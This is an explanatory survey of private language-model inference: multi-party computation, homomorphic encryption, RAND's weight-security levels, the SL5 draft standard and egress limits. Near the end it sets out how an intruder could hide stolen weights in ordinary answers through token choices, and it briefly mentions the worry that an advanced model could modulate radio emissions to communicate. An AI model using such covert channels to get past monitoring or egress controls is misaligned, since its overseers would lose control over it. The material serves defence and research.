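With an eight-token prompt, PUMA produced the first token in about 200 seconds and sent 1.8 gigabytes of data between the servers. The second token took another 164 seconds and 2.1 gigabytes. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take about nine hours.

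The approximations barely affected the model's predictions. On 50 samples of text, PUMA's perplexity, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better, was 14.53, compared with 14.59 for the ordinary model. The tiny improvement is probably due to chance. In one example, PUMA and the ordinary model generated identical text for more than 20 tokens.

The speed result depends on a network that doesn't fit the security argument very well. Dong and colleagues assume that competing companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft host the three servers and so are unlikely to collude. But the speed result comes from a network with a round trip of 0.15 milliseconds, which is typical of machines in the same data centre. In a separate test, GeLU took about five times as long on a network with a 10-millisecond round trip as on a fast local one.

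PUMA also protects only against semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. The guarantee holds if at most one of the three servers does this. PUMA does not protect against malicious parties, which may break the protocol, for example by sending false numbers.

### Faster protocols since PUMA

SIGMA, which Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues published in 2024, uses function secret sharing to reduce the communication between servers that comparisons require. In a simplified version, a dealer picks a random mask r and writes a table with the answer to "is x below −4?" for every possible value of x + r. The dealer splits each answer into two random-looking bits and gives one to each server. The servers reveal x + r to each other and look up that row in their tables, which gives each server a share of the answer without another message.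 With 64-bit numbers the table would have 2⁶⁴ rows, so function secret sharing compresses each server's table into a short key that can produce any row.

The servers can use each key only once, and running a language model takes a very large number of comparisons. For a 64-token prompt to LLaMA-7B, SIGMA needed 146 gigabytes of keys and other prepared material. FuseFSS reduced this to 134 gigabytes by turning each function into one batch of comparisons and one table lookup. It also reduced the running time from 10.9 to 8.9 seconds, with one modern GPU per server.

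Those timings exclude preparing the keys and sending them to the servers. Ma and colleagues assume a local network speed of one gigabyte a second, at which moving 134 gigabytes over one connection would take more than two minutes. By default, FuseFSS also treats the model's weights as public, so it protects the prompt but not the model.

*Secure Outlier-Aware Large Language Model Inference* (Zhao and Fang, 2026) presents SOAL, a system based on the fact that a few of a language model's internal values are far larger than the rest. By handling these outliers properly, SOAL can use faster protocols designed for a narrower range of numbers. This makes softmax more than five times faster, and makes SiLU (a relative of GeLU) and a simpler form of layer normalisation about twice as fast. The gain for a whole model is smaller. For example, if softmax took a quarter of the total time, making it five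 times faster would save 20%.

*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts MPC to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. This reduces computation in ordinary inference, but the choice of expert reveals something about the token. Running every expert would hide the choice but lose the saving. SecMoE instead uses homomorphic encryption to select one expert's weights, so the server runs a single expert without learning which one.

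SecMoE involves only two parties, the customer and the model's owner. With eight input tokens and a 7-billion-parameter model of 128 experts, inference on a local network took 12.1 minutes and required 2.9 gigabytes of communication. BumbleBee, an earlier two-party system, took 32.3 minutes and required 19.1 gigabytes. But each token uses only a small part of this model, so running it takes much less computation than running LLaMA-7B.

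Tang and colleagues make the matrix products smaller by replacing a large matrix of weights with two thin ones whose product is nearly the same. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns needs about 16.8 million multiplications per token, while two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 512 need 4.2 million. But the extra matrix product adds messages and a truncation, which in one test reduced an 11.4% gain to 7%. By skipping the first truncation and sending data while the processors are still calculating, they improved overall performance by up to 25% in a protocol for any number of parties and 33% in one for three parties.

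### Which speed-ups can be compared

PUMA's 200 seconds and FuseFSS's 8.9 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that MPC has become more than 20 times faster. The two results differ in hardware, number of servers, prompt length, whether the system hides the weights, and whether the time includes preparation. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examines 62 published systems for such differences.

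Every possible pair of systems, 1,891 in all, was compared on eight points, including the threat model, the type of model, how closely it matched the original, the network and the costs counted. Only one pair, Euston and NEXUS, passed on every point. Both use homomorphic encryption, so no pair of MPC systems passed. Even the Euston and NEXUS papers differ on whether the total time should include the user's own preparation.

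The exact count depends on judgement. Das and colleagues had a language model extract the same facts independently, and its answers matched theirs 70% of the time before they resolved the differences. But the overall result doesn't depend on a few doubtful cases, since 1,422 pairs clearly conflicted over the threat model or the number and role of the parties. Missing information was a smaller problem. Of the 395 pairs that tested similar models, 339 had a definite conflict and 55 failed only because a paper left something out.

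Comparisons within one paper can be more reliable. Ma and colleagues ran SIGMA and FuseFSS on the same machines and changed only how the systems handle the functions between matrix products. FuseFSS was 1.24 to 1.50 times faster on small models and 1.09 to 1.22 times faster on LLaMA-7B, which is good evidence of a modest improvement. Such tests are rare because other systems can be hard to run. When Ma and colleagues tried, one system's script failed on their GPU, and BumbleBee's GPU version would not compile.

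Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tried to solve this problem by testing whether earlier systems were reproducible and rerunning representative ones under standard conditions. They used the results to advise on which trade-offs suit a particular setting, which is more useful to someone choosing a system than a list of each paper's best speed-up. Das and colleagues found that no headline gain in the 62 papers they reviewed came from better cryptography alone, although it contributed to 49 of them.

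The table gives their figures for the resources needed per token. These are a rough guide to scale and cannot be used as a ranking. The last column is their projection for a model with 70 billion parameters.

| System | Who computes | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Data sent per token | Projected time, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two servers and a dealer | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | About 115 seconds |
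| PUMA | Three servers | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | About 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Customer and provider | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | About 2.3 hours |

Ordinary inference with a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token, and each token is only a few bytes of text. Das and colleagues estimate that secure multi-party computation makes inference 1,000 to 100,000 times slower, whereas confidential computing slows it only slightly.

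Faster processors would help only up to a point, because the servers also have to move large amounts of data. For a 70-billion-parameter model, SIGMA would need about 1.4 terabytes of keys for each query, which would take 20 minutes to move even over a fast local network. The three systems in the table would also exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

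### When the pieces come together

Any two of PUMA's three operators can combine their shares to read every prompt and recover the weights. They can do this privately after the computation, so nothing in the protocol would reveal it. Dong and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that large cloud companies won't collude. But the three they name are all American, so the US government might be able to compel two of them to hand over their shares.

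Other protocols rely on different trust assumptions. With additive sharing among several servers, the servers can recover a secret only if all of them collude. In SIGMA, the dealer is a weak point because it knows the masks. If it colludes with either server, they can subtract the mask from the value that the servers revealed. In BumbleBee and SecMoE, the customer takes part in the computation, so there is no second company that could secretly give the provider the missing share. BumbleBee takes longer to run partly because it doesn't rely on a second company.

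An intruder who breaks into enough servers has the same power as colluding operators. Hosting the servers at separate companies helps less if they all run the same software, since one remote code execution flaw might work on all of them. ShadowMQ showed how easily the same mistake can spread even between different projects. Dragos found signs that one attacker had broken into two inference providers. Separate administrators, separate credentials and independently written software would make it harder to break into more than one server, though independently written software is expensive.

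The weights are more exposed to a patient intruder than the prompts, because the servers can use the same shares of the weights for many customers. An intruder could copy the shares from one server in June and from another in July, and combine them to recover the weights. The servers can prevent this by regularly changing the shares without changing their total. In the earlier example, they could add 30 to server A's 62 and subtract 30 from server B's 45. An intruder who combined the old 62 with the new 15 would get 77 instead of 7.

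MPC also doesn't hide what the answers reveal, so distillation still works. Dong and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks based on the results. Operators can usually see the lengths of the prompt and answer, but they shouldn't be able to see the length of each word, which Whisper Leak exploited, because the shares of every token are the same size.

### Servers that cheat and models that change

A malicious server may be able to learn about the prompt as well as spoil the answer. Suppose server B sends a false number in the Beaver example, so that d appears to be 5 instead of 4. The servers then calculate 12 + 20 + 3 + 5 = 40, which is too large by 5, the customer's secret value. If the operator of server B later sees the wrong answer, or only learns that the customer complained, that may reveal something about the prompt.

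Protocols with malicious security detect such changes. A common method gives every shared number a tag, which is the number multiplied by a secret key that the servers also hold only as shares. Anyone who changes the number also has to change the tag to match, and can't calculate the new tag without the key. The servers check the tags before they release the answer. The tags require extra computation and communication, which few developers of private language models have accepted. Das and colleagues count 55 semi-honest systems, 4 with malicious security and 3 whose assumptions are unclear.

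Even with malicious security, customers can't verify which model they are using. Malicious security ensures that the servers compute correctly on the shares they received, but the owner could have shared a smaller, cheaper model. To rule this out, the owner could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and prove that the shares match it, but the proof would have to cover billions of hidden numbers and would add work to an already slow computation.

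Customers can check an open model with less overhead by running a few prompts on their own copy and comparing the answers. This works unusually well with MPC, because the owner can't read the prompts and so can't recognise a test and switch to the proper model. Small rounding differences may occasionally change a token, so one mismatch is weak evidence that the owner ran a different model. The test is much weaker for a private model, because the customer has no copy for comparison.

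### Why shuffling the values was not enough

Some researchers have tried to avoid the overhead of MPC by shuffling a model's internal values instead of splitting them. The customer or a trusted server puts the values in a secret order, and an ordinary server applies a function such as GeLU to them at full speed. The customer then restores the order. The result is exact because the function acts on each value separately.

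Shuffling a list of 4,096 values leaves the values themselves unchanged, so an attacker can identify the word that produced them without finding the right order. The astronomical number of possible orders therefore doesn't protect the word. Suppose "doctor" produces the values 0.2, −1.3 and 0.7, and "lawyer" produces 0.5, −0.9 and 0.1. An attacker who sees 0.7, 0.2 and −1.3 can sort all three lists and recognise "doctor".

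If the model is public, the attacker can calculate the values for every possible token. In most text generators, the values for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering a 50-token prompt this way would take at most 1.6 million attempts, compared with up to 32,000⁵⁰ if the attacker had to guess the whole prompt at once.

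Keeping the model private doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Das and colleagues mention recent attacks that recovered weights protected by shuffling, and others that reconstructed inputs from the internal values of models split between two machines. Secret sharing avoids this weakness because a fresh random share is equally consistent with every possible value, so an attacker has no pattern to match.

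### Screening prompts that the provider cannot read

Model providers look for customers who want help with crimes or are copying the model, but MPC would prevent providers from reading the prompts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that faster private inference may make it harder to prevent abuse. They propose verifying who has access, limiting the number of requests, and checking answers at authorised points where the system reveals them anyway.

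The first two measures work without reading anything. A limit on requests would also slow distillation, although a determined competitor could spread its requests over many accounts. Checking the answers is harder because, in PUMA, only the customer puts the answer together, so the provider has nothing to check. The proposal suits a company whose employees all receive their answers through a gateway it controls, but it doesn't cover a criminal using the service alone.

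Another possibility is to run a small classifier on the shared prompt and reveal only whether it raises an alarm. FuseFSS ran BERT-base, a model of about 110 million parameters often used for classification, on 128 tokens in 1.15 seconds. This would add little to the time a large model needs. The provider would still have to decide how to handle false alarms, because nobody could read the prompt to check the classifier.

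### Where MPC is practical today

Companies already use MPC for lighter calculations, such as combining confidential statistics or signing with a cryptographic key split between machines. Its use with language models is still mainly a subject of research. The tests of PUMA and the later systems described here used short prompts under controlled conditions, and none of the papers describes a commercial service.

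According to Das and colleagues, the largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, and has not grown since. Their figures exclude a 70-billion-parameter test that encrypted only part of the computation and a 16.4-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses about 2.8 billion parameters per token. Leading commercial models have more than a trillion parameters.

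Most of the published tests use models about the size of BERT, for which MPC is much closer to practical. Ma and colleagues project that FuseFSS would take about 3.4 seconds to run BERT-base on a local network and 9.9 seconds on a slower one, not counting preparation. A hospital could accept that delay when classifying a confidential record, but hardly in a conversation with a model that takes at least that long to produce each token.

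## Homomorphic encryption: running a transformer on encrypted input

Homomorphic encryption lets one server do the computation alone, whereas secure multi-party computation needs either several organisations that won't collude or a customer who keeps exchanging data with the provider. The user encrypts a prompt and sends it, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers without having the key, and the user decrypts the answer. The computation is slow. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) took about ten minutes to run a 110-million-parameter model once on 128 tokens.

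### Calculating 2x + 3y without the key

Suppose a server has weights 2 and 3, and a user wants it to calculate 2x + 3y without learning that x is 5 and y is 4. In this toy version of the encryption, all numbers wrap round at 10,000. The user chooses a secret key, 321, and multiplies x and y by 10 to leave room for small errors.

To encrypt x, the user picks a random number, 45, and multiplies it by the key to get 14,445, which wraps to 4,445. The user then adds 50 (the scaled x) and a small random error, here 1, and sends the pair (45, 4,496). For y, the user picks 62 and an error of −1, which gives (62, 9,941).

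The server multiplies the first pair by 2 and the second by 3, then adds them:

(2 × 45 + 3 × 62, 2 × 4,496 + 3 × 9,941) = (276, 38,815)

The second number wraps to 8,815. The user multiplies 276 by the key, which gives 8,596 after wrapping, and subtracts this from 8,815 to get 219. Dividing by 10 gives 21.9, close to the correct answer of 22.

The errors make the answer slightly wrong, but they protect the key. Without them, anyone who knew a few of the private values could work out the key with ordinary algebra. The toy key is still easy to find by trying all 10,000 possibilities, but a key in THOR consists of 65,536 numbers.

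A transformer also has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, because in attention, the step that relates each token to the others, both factors come from the prompt. The product of two ciphertexts depends on the square of the key, so the server must convert it back to the original key with special material that the user provides, a conversion called key switching. The errors also grow faster. In the example, the server would in effect multiply 51 by 39 and get 1,989 instead of 2,000.

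### Slots, levels and bootstrapping

THOR uses CKKS, an encryption scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS treats the small errors that encryption introduces like the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic. This suits language models because they tolerate small inaccuracies.

It also packs many numbers into one ciphertext, each in its own slot. THOR's ciphertexts have 32,768 slots, and a single addition or multiplication acts on all of them at once. The server can't pick out one slot, but it can rotate the whole row. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Homomorphic Matrix Computation for Secure Transformer Inference*, explain how to multiply by a matrix under these restrictions. Suppose the server also wants 4x + y:

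1. It multiplies the slots (x, y) by (2, 1) to get (2x, y).
2. It rotates the original slots to (y, x) and multiplies them by (3, 4) to get (3y, 4x).
3. It adds the two results to get (2x + 3y, 4x + y).

The pairs (2, 1) and (3, 4) are the diagonals of the weight matrix. Rotations also require key switching, which takes most of the time in such calculations. Moon and colleagues arranged the matrices along their diagonals, which reduced the number of key switches in one step of attention from 2,612 in an earlier system to 180.

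The number of successive multiplications is also limited. Multiplying the scaled values 50 and 40 gives 2,000, which includes the scaling factor of 10 twice. The server divides by 10 to remove the extra factor, but this also lowers the point at which numbers wrap from 10,000 to 1,000. Each such division uses up one level, and after a few more multiplications no room remains. Multiplying by a weight usually uses a level too, because real weights are fractions and need scaling, while additions and rotations use none.

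THOR's ciphertexts allow 13 levels before the server has to refresh them by bootstrapping. To bootstrap, the server uses an encrypted copy of the key to carry out the decryption arithmetic while the data stays encrypted. This produces a new ciphertext that holds the same numbers and has room for more multiplications. In CKKS, bootstrapping doesn't remove the errors that have built up, and it adds a small one of its own. Bootstrapping took 338 of THOR's 626 seconds.

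### Replacing softmax with polynomials

A server that can only add and multiply can compute only polynomials, such as 3x² + x. Softmax contains an exponential and a division, so it needs a polynomial approximation. So do GeLU, layer normalisation and tanh, an S-shaped function near the end of the model. PUMA could choose between pieces of a curve by comparing numbers, but a comparison isn't a polynomial either.

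In *THE-X*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2022) replaced these functions with simpler ones. Their server still could not apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, so it sent the encrypted values back to the user. The user decrypted them, applied ReLU and encrypted the results again. Moon and colleagues object that this takes a lot of communication and reveals some of the model's internal values to the user.

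THOR keeps the whole calculation on the server, which makes the number of levels important. Levels depend on how many multiplications have to follow one another, not on the total. The server can calculate x² after one multiplication, x³ and x⁴ after two, everything up to x⁸ after three, and everything up to x¹⁶ after four. A polynomial of degree 15, whose highest power is x¹⁵, therefore needs about four levels:

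Levels ≈ log₂(degree + 1) = log₂ 16 = 4

Multiplying the powers by their coefficients can add another level. For tanh, THOR applies a degree-15 polynomial, then a second that corrects the first one's errors. Their composition has degree 225 but uses only about eight levels. For GeLU, THOR uses polynomials of degree 31 and 27, which take about ten levels.

Softmax is harder because its inputs cover a wide range. In the data that Moon and colleagues used to test their method, the scores could lie anywhere from −70 to 70. THOR handles them in four steps:

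1. It subtracts 70 from every score, which doesn't change the softmax and puts all the scores between −140 and 0.
2. It divides the scores by 8 and approximates their exponentials with a polynomial, which is accurate enough over this smaller range.
3. It squares the results and divides each by their total. This gives the softmax of a quarter of the original scores.
4. It squares and divides by the total twice more. Each round doubles the scores, so the last one gives the softmax of the originals.

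For example, squaring the softmax outputs 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing each by their total gives about 0.69 and 0.31, which is the softmax of scores twice as far apart.

The server also has to divide by multiplying. To find 1/0.8, it can start with a guess of 1 and repeatedly multiply the guess by (2 − 0.8 × guess). The guesses become 1.2, 1.248 and 1.249997, approaching the correct answer of 1.25. THOR uses a faster version of this method. Even so, softmax takes 30 levels after the first exponentials, with one bootstrapping in each of its three rounds.

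These approximations work only within the range their designers expected. Outside it, a polynomial can quickly reach enormous values, and the server can't detect this because the scores are encrypted. PUMA guards against out-of-range scores by subtracting the largest score first, but finding that score under homomorphic encryption would take many computationally intensive comparisons.

### Ten minutes to compare two sentences

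Moon and colleagues tested THOR on the 12-layer model BERT-base, using one NVIDIA A100 GPU. The task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each decision took 10.43 minutes. Matrix products accounted for about 37% of the time, and the approximated functions for about 9%, not counting the bootstrapping they required.

THOR was right 84.80% of the time, compared with 85.29% for the ordinary model. The standard validation set for this task has 408 sentence pairs, so the difference is only two pairs. Moon and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the encrypted arithmetic, because the approximations alone scored slightly better than the original model. But that improvement is also only two pairs, so the test can't reliably separate the effect of the approximations from that of the arithmetic errors. Overall, the model was about as accurate on this task with encryption as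 without it.

NEXUS, an earlier system that also leaves all the work to the server, was designed to process many inputs together. It averaged 37.3 seconds per input for a batch of 128 on four A100s. Moon and colleagues calculate that a single input would take about 79 minutes, although they give 2.7 hours in their conference slides. THOR is therefore roughly 8 or 16 times faster for a single input, depending on which figure is right.

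### Later systems and the step to text generation

Researchers have since cut the waiting time by using more GPUs or by combining homomorphic encryption with another method. *AEGIS* (2026) splits encrypted BERT-base inference among several GPUs. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption for the large matrix products and two-party computation for most of the other functions, so it doesn't need bootstrapping. *Cerium* (2025) is a framework that generates efficient GPU programs for encrypted calculations.

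| System | Model and test | Time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | BERT-base, 128 tokens, four A100s | About 79 minutes | One classification |
| THOR | BERT-base, 128 tokens, one A100 | 10.4 minutes | One classification |
| AEGIS | BERT-base, 128 tokens, four A100s | 3.2 minutes | One classification |
| AEGIS | BERT-base, 2,048 tokens, four A100s | 83.9 minutes | One classification |
| FESC | Mamba-base, 128 tokens, one A100 | 4.4 minutes | One classification |
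| FESC | Mamba-base, 2,048 tokens, one A100 | 77.3 minutes | One classification |
| Cerium | BERT-base, several GPUs | 8.8 seconds | One pass |
| Cerium | Llama3-8B, several GPUs | 43 seconds | First token only |

The AEGIS figures come from Zhu and colleagues. They list EncryptedLLM and MOAI as fully homomorphic systems tested on 128 tokens, but leave both out of their timing comparison because the workloads differed too much from their own.

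FESC handles long documents well because Zhu and colleagues replaced attention with Mamba-2, a type of model that reads the text in order and updates a running summary. Attention compares every token with every other, so a text 16 times as long needs 256 times as many comparisons. For that same increase in length, running time increased by a factor of 17.6 for FESC and 26.2 for AEGIS.

In return, the user's computer must take part throughout and exchange 73.8 gigabytes with the server for a 2,048-token document. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer alone would take more than an hour and a half. Zhu and colleagues estimated that a full encrypted test on their three sets of legal, scientific and patent documents would take one GPU 823 days, so they checked a tenth of the documents. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the same model's accuracy without encryption.

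None of the results in the table covers generating a complete answer. BERT runs once to label a text, whereas a chatbot has to run its model again for every token it writes. *CryptoGen* (2026) points out that most encrypted systems keep nothing from one run to the next, so they can't reuse earlier work as an ordinary server does with its KV cache. *CryptoGen* adds an encrypted cache and uses two-party computation for non-polynomial functions. *Cachemir* (2026) adds an encrypted cache for Llama-3-8B using homomorphic encryption alone, and nearly halves the time spent on bootstrapping by choosing better points to do it.

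Either the server or the user also has to choose each new token. The server would again have to make comparisons, this time to find the largest of about 128,000 encrypted scores. The user could instead decrypt the scores, choose a token and send it back encrypted, but would then have to stay connected for the whole answer.

### Comparing run times and dedicated chips

A short time per input can hide a long wait, as NEXUS shows. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports 29.98 seconds per input on one A100, 2.2 to 20.1 times faster than earlier systems on the same GPU. But this is also an amortised time, meaning the time for a batch divided by the number of inputs. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) criticises the field for testing one narrow setup and reporting one kind of speed. *A New Benchmarking Suite for FHE* (fully homomorphic encryption) calls for developers to report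 times for both single inputs and batches, along with memory, data traffic and lost accuracy. It also requires a minimum security level, since weaker encryption can make a system look faster.

Dedicated chips could speed up the arithmetic, but there is still little evidence for language models. In tests on smaller programs, Cerium's GPUs matched the speed of the chip design CraterLake. ARK was up to 2.3 times as fast as the GPUs, and Cinnamon, which combines several chips, was up to 4.4 times as fast. The speeds of all three research designs come from simulation, so the comparison doesn't show how fast a manufactured chip would run a language model. Memory is another obstacle, because the server has to convert the weights into the same packed format as the prompt, which makes them much larger. Cerium reduces the memory this takes by a factor of more than 100.

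### What the server can still see and change

The key stays on the user's device, so an intruder who takes over the server finds only encrypted prompts. With homomorphic encryption, the SGLang flaw that exposed readable requests at NEAR AI would have exposed only encrypted ones. The operator can still see who sent a request, when, and usually how long it was. Anyone who breaks into the user's device can get the key and read everything.

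In THOR, the model's weights sit unencrypted on the server, so an intruder can copy them as easily as from an ordinary inference server. The user also needs a copy of the table that turns tokens into numbers, because this step happens before encryption. In BERT-base, that table holds about a fifth of the model's weights.

The encryption also doesn't prove that the answer is correct. Moon and colleagues assume a semi-honest server, so THOR has no defence against one that runs a cheaper model or changes the result. If the model is public, the user could check the answer against their own copy, as with MPC, but someone who can run a model as small as BERT-base at home has little reason to wait ten minutes for an encrypted answer. The method makes more sense when the provider wants to keep the model private, but then the user has no copy to check against.

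## Keeping model weights from leaving: RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

To keep a model's weights secret, its owner has to make them hard to reach and slow to copy. Encrypting prompts does not protect the weights. RAND's 2024 study of model theft defines five security levels for protecting weights, SL1 to SL5. In March 2026, a non-profit group published the first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest level.

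### Five levels for five classes of attacker

RAND started by listing 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. They range from planting a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device to a military takeover of the building. Most are familiar to any security team, such as exploiting old software, guessing passwords and bribing employees. Five are specific to AI, and two of those copy a model using its answers, without access to the weights file.

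RAND interviewed 32 experts and used their views to estimate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each of its five classes of attacker was to succeed with each attack method. It assigns each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly use the method it blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups but higher for states, so the defences against them are needed only at SL4 or SL5. The scores are rough averages of the experts' opinions, and the experts agreed less about states than about weaker attackers.

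| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular updates, multifactor login, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, keys in a management system, compulsory outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that resists copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
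| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on output, encrypted memory for weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

The growing number of layers reflects an assumption that a capable attacker will get through some of them. If each layer failed one time in ten, independently of the others, two would fail together one time in 100, and eight one time in 100 million. But eight layers that run the same operating system would not be fully independent, because one flaw in that system could make them all fail.

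Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights through a forgotten backup or a bribed engineer.

### Which levels developers claim

RAND's security levels are a guide rather than a certification scheme, so a company that cites one is describing its own plan or judgement. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compares two published plans. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's safety framework called for SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 doesn't cover attacks by insiders or criminal syndicates. According to Nevo, version 2 of OpenAI's framework committed to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

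These documents describe the companies' plans, so they are not evidence of the security level either company had reached. Nevo, the RAND study's first author, worked from the published plans and did not report an inspection.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A company that has prepared should be able to switch to that level within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft that covers only the requirements with long lead times.

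The SL5 standard is written as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, but each organisation chooses which actions. The SL5 overlay emphasises operations on protected models and their keys, and requires at least one of the two people approving an operation on weights to hold the highest staff clearance. A company that already uses the catalogue can see what it would have to change to meet the standard.

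The think tank FAI recommends a similar approach for AI data centres in general. Its *Data Center Security Standards for AI* proposes starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and noting where the networks that connect AI chips need different controls. NIST has also begun its own work on the subject. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July, builds on NIST's earlier guidance for supercomputers.

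In the SL5 draft, the network for developing and using protected models has no outside connections. Inside it, smaller "weight enclaves" contain the machines that need the weights, for example to train or run a model. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, so researchers can't experiment there by typing commands. They do most of their experiments in the wider network, where the rules are looser. Each enclave has to fit in one building. Enclaves may not have a direct network connection to each other, so staff have to carry large files between them on encrypted drives.

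The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following someone else in. Wireless devices are not allowed.

Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. Racks that hold protected models therefore need metal enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary these signals to communicate. FAI finds that current data-centre standards rarely recommend enough protection outside classified sites.

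AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an intruder controlled the rest of the computer. That means encrypting the data that passes between chips, proving which software is running, and resisting physical tampering. Current chips do only some of this. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for instance, still relies on the protected environment in the main processor to isolate its memory. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to get the weights out, and current chips have no defence against this.

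Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the top two levels also have interviews. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, where staff also accept restrictions on their later employment. Two cleared people must be present in the secure areas at all times, and anyone without clearance needs an escort.

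All of this has to start years ahead because some decisions are hard to reverse. A chip maker must include security features before it sends a design to the factory, and rebuilding a finished data centre to add a radio shield is expensive. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to talk to chip makers while the chips are still being designed.

The draft is weaker on outside checks. In the government system, an official accredits a secure room, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would do it. A company could meet the standard in good faith and still miss a weakness that an outsider would notice.

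### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

An egress limit is a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. It suits weights because the files are so large:

Time to copy = size of the weights / permitted rate

A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte. A thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second. The slower rate gives the owner time to notice and cut the connection. The thief could halve the time by storing each weight in half a byte, though this would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

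The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the whole network. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If every server could send 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take 100 seconds.

An intruder may also be able to change a limit set in software. From SL4 upwards, RAND therefore requires hardware-enforced limits, which still work when nobody has noticed the intruder. The SL5 draft puts them at the edge of every weight enclave.

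Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a rate, because it depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants a theft to take. A limit of about 32 kilobytes a second would make copying one terabyte take a year. At four bytes per token, that allows about 8,000 tokens a second, or 80 AI agents each writing 100 tokens a second. A company that wants models to do much of its research would soon need a higher limit.

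The draft suggests several ways to save bandwidth. The company could remove the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, send only summarised results, or move the systems that need the most data into the enclave. The protected model could also send out experiment plans for less capable models in the wider network to carry out.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced egress limits, which restrict how fast data can leave the systems holding its model weights, as part of the stronger security adopted with Claude Opus 4. It called the limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed. It didn't publish the permitted rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

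### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A public service has to let much more data out. If it gives a billion answers of 1,000 tokens a day, at four bytes per token, it sends out about 4 terabytes a day, or an average of 46 megabytes a second. Any limit that allows this much traffic also allows a thief to send out a terabyte of weights in six hours, if the thief can disguise them as answers.

An intruder who controls the inference server could smuggle out the weights using steganography, which hides a message inside harmless-looking material. When the model assigns "big" and "large" similar probabilities, the intruder could return "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1. An accomplice with a customer account would collect the answers and decode them. The text would read normally, so filters that check for long strings of numbers or improbable wording would miss it.

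Rinberg and colleagues found a way to limit this. A server normally chooses between likely tokens using a random number, which it calculates from a starting value called a seed. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and the server returns "big" for any random number below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.35, the server must return "big". A trusted second server with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and detect if the first one returned "large".

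Even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different tokens from the same seed. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which slightly changes the probabilities. If the seed produces a number very close to the boundary between two tokens, such as 0.59999 when the boundary is 0.6, that small change can result in a different token. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could vary in this way. A thief could hide data in the choice of these tokens, but with two options for each, a 1,000-token answer could carry only about 20 bits.

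The second server reads the finished answer in one pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it, and it needs to check only a random sample of answers.

With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reduced the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of the traffic. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, the minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model undetected would rise from about one day to more than 200. The billion-answer service sends four times as much, so at the same percentage the minimum would be about 50 days.

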